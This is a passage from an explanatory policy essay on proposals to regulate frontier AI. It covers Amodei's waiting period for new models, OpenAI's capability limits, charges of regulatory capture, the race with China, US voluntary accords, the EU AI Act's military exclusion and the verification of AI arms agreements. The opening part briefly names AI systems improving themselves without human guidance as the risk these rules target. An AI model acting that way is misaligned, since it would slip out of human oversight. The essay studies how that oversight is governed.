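He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. He rejected a complete pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

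Amodei wants the waiting period to prevent AI systems from building ever better versions of themselves without human guidance. Researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the extra speed of the new one. The rule would therefore slow companies more when a new model sped up research more. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay research by 10 to 15 days if the new model made it 20% faster, and by 30 to 45 days if the model doubled its speed.

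Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends a wait of at least 60 days for everyone, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it. Still, Anthropic's unwillingness to wait 60 days alone supports his case for a law.

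Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

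Amodei also thinks companies can influence each other to adopt safer practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. This may work for practices that help with hiring and take little time or money, but it is less likely to persuade a company to delay its best model for two months.

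In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a different kind of limit, on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

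A waiting period ends even if no one has found a way to make the model safe, while a limit tied to safeguards holds until the company can produce evidence that they work. But someone has to decide what evidence is good enough, and OpenAI's earlier plan for a federal law, from June, was weak on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan described in much more detail how federal law would override state laws than how anyone would measure models, set thresholds or choose assessors.

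A federal law that overrides state laws can lower the minimum that every company must meet. If Congress passed a weak testing law that cancelled California's stronger rules, companies could do less than they do now. Amodei therefore wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### Who would gain from the rules

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customize. A $5 million audit would take 0.5% of a $1 billion research budget, but a quarter of a start-up's $20 million budget.

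Anthropic's June proposal would have exempted that start-up. Quartz (2026) reports that the proposal covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. A law with these thresholds would answer much of Sacks's complaint about start-ups. But VandeHei and Allen point out that smaller models carry risks too, especially if people can download and modify them. Exempting small companies also lets them launch without testing, which puts more competitive pressure on the large companies that must test.

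The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against the waiting period, which could hurt the leading company. Anthropic applies its own waiting period only to models that advance the frontier. If a law did the same, the leader would wait most often, and companies behind it could catch up.

Some critics want regulation but don't trust the companies to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed his rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. A legislature will need advice from the companies because they know their models best, but it can get the same information from evaluators who do not work for them.

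Others think the companies offer far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's plan to driving slightly slower through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, so six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks.

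### Whether restraint helps China

Trump's objection is about rivals that an American law would not cover. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reports that he has answered calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage.

How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on the rule. Suppose American companies are five months ahead of Chinese ones. If outside testing delays every release by ten weeks, their lead in released products shrinks by ten weeks. It does not shrink again with the next model if engineers keep working during the tests. Delays in using new models for research do add up. If each new model speeds up research by 20%, waiting 60 to 90 days to use each of four generations would set American companies back 40 to 60 days in total. If each model doubles the speed, they would fall back 120 to 180 days,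 which could use up the whole lead.

Trump's argument is therefore stronger against waiting periods than against tests. Amodei's answer is to keep restricting exports to China, which would help preserve the lead, while seeking an agreement with Beijing. Since August 2023, China has itself required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment, although much of the assessment concerns political content. The rule doesn't cover systems that aren't offered to the public, so it would not require the army to test a weapon.

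Slowing down could also prolong a dangerous period. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster, more open race could be more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that the race itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and competition makes openness less likely. Her argument is also compatible with testing rules that make rivals' progress easier to see.

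### What governments require now

Most American testing of frontier models rests on agreements rather than law. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the tests that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to in May 2026. Officials had renegotiated those agreements from the Biden years, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). The main arrangements in the United States and Europe are now as follows:

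| Arrangement | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Government tests of participating companies' models before release | Voluntary |
| White House review framework, August 2026 | Government review of frontier models before release, on unpublished terms | Voluntary |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee | Voluntary |
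| EU AI Act | Testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, and of systems for high-risk civilian uses | Binding, with the high-risk duties due to start later |

Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House shared its August framework with selected companies but refused to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models, if any, the framework exempts, or how hard the tests are. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. A common minimum can reassure a company only if the company knows what its rivals have to do.

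Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the September accord. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The outside auditor would assess whether a company's safety controls work, which could reveal skipped tests. But the accord creates no new legal requirements, so a signatory that broke it would mainly risk its reputation. By 2 December, VandeHei and Allen had seen no new laws or real enforcement. The White House is considering making the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

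The American government can also stop a model without a new law. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls. The Institute for Law & AI lists other existing powers that might apply to frontier AI, including the Defense Production Act and consumer protection law. Such interventions can stop a particular model, but they do not establish in advance which tests companies should run. A company that expects officials to decide case by case may invest in lobbying them instead of in testing.

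Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations normally counts as posing "systemic risk". The developer must test the model by standard methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks the tests reveal. The developer runs these tests itself, but the European Commission can demand access to the model and carry out its own. The Commission can also order the developer to withdraw a model and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

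The Act also covers AI for high-risk civilian uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure. Developers must test these systems before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance. The technical standards needed for these duties were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to link when the duties start to when the standards are available, as Fudan University describes.

The EU AI Act also applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe, so it holds American and Chinese companies to a common minimum without a treaty. But it covers only the European market, so a company can still launch at home first and sell in Europe after finishing the tests, keeping its head start outside Europe.

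### Europe's exclusion of military systems

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, no matter who operates them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a European testing law for weapons would have met strong resistance. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, opened for signature in 2024, also excludes national defence.

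The AI Act's military exclusion depends on how people use a system, not on how dangerous it is. The Act may require a company to test a radar classifier it sells to a civilian airport, but it imposes no requirements on a similar classifier built only for an air-defence battery, even though a mistake could lead the battery to shoot down an airliner. The Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model on the public market to test it, but any duty to test it with military crews has to come from national law or the armed force's own rules.

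The exclusion also leaves suppliers without legal protection if they insist on limits that an armed force dislikes. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other systems by September 2026. A European company in the same position would have only its contract to rely on. The Pentagon dispute was about uses rather than tests, but a supplier that insisted on eight more months of trials could also lose the work to a less careful rival. If a law required every supplier to complete the same trials, the armed force would gain nothing by switching.

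National governments could pass such a law without a treaty. It would stop suppliers from undercutting each other on safety, but a country's armed forces would still fear that a foreign enemy was skipping safety trials.

### Checking an agreement between states

To remove that fear, rival states would need an agreement they could verify. If the United States and China agreed to test certain weapons to a common standard, each would have to know that:

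- the other had declared every system the agreement covered
- it had run the agreed tests in the agreed conditions, and had reported the failures
- the software in the field was the version that had passed
- later updates had gone through the tests too.

Missile limits are easier to verify than rules on AI. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A missile is large, takes months to build and needs a launcher, so hiding many extra missiles means hiding factories and bases as well. Software has no visible size, and a state can copy it to every unit in minutes.

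Suppose a state has 200 air-defence batteries and secretly runs untested software on ten of them. If inspectors choose 18 batteries at random and can recognise the untested version, they have a 62% chance of finding at least one violation. But if the state has an hour's warning, it can load the approved version on all ten, and the chance drops to zero.

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a piece of software, and changing even one character of the software produces a different code. Inspectors could record the fingerprint of the version that passed testing, then compare it with the fingerprint of the software in batteries they choose at random. They would not have to read the software, so the state could keep its design secret. But a state could rig a battery to display the correct fingerprint while running other software, so both sides would have to trust the chip that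 calculates it. Every update also changes the fingerprint. A state that updated 40 systems weekly would produce about 2,000 new versions a year, each with its own test record to check.

Inspectors would also need to know that the tests were conducted honestly. The two states could agree on a sealed computer that takes in one side's software and the other's secret test cases, and reports only the number of failures. An enemy would still learn from that number how reliable the weapon is. The test cases could also reveal secrets, such as how the inspectors' own aircraft appear on radar. And the computer would test only software, so it could not show whether crews had trained in snow.

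Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that these problems put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need specialised facilities that outsiders can observe, but military and civilian AI are often nearly identical. Inspectors who looked closely enough to verify an agreement would also see a country's military and commercial secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce common standards that would make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing markets. The standards could make it easier to find the systems an agreement covers, but inspectors would still have to check how each state had tested them.

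An agreement to limit the largest training runs would in one respect be easier to verify than Amodei's waiting period, because those runs need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. The waiting period has no such outward sign, since it applies to a model the company has already trained. Evaluators inside Anthropic could see whether the company waited 60 days, but an American official could not know whether a Chinese developer did the same unless China let in similar evaluators.
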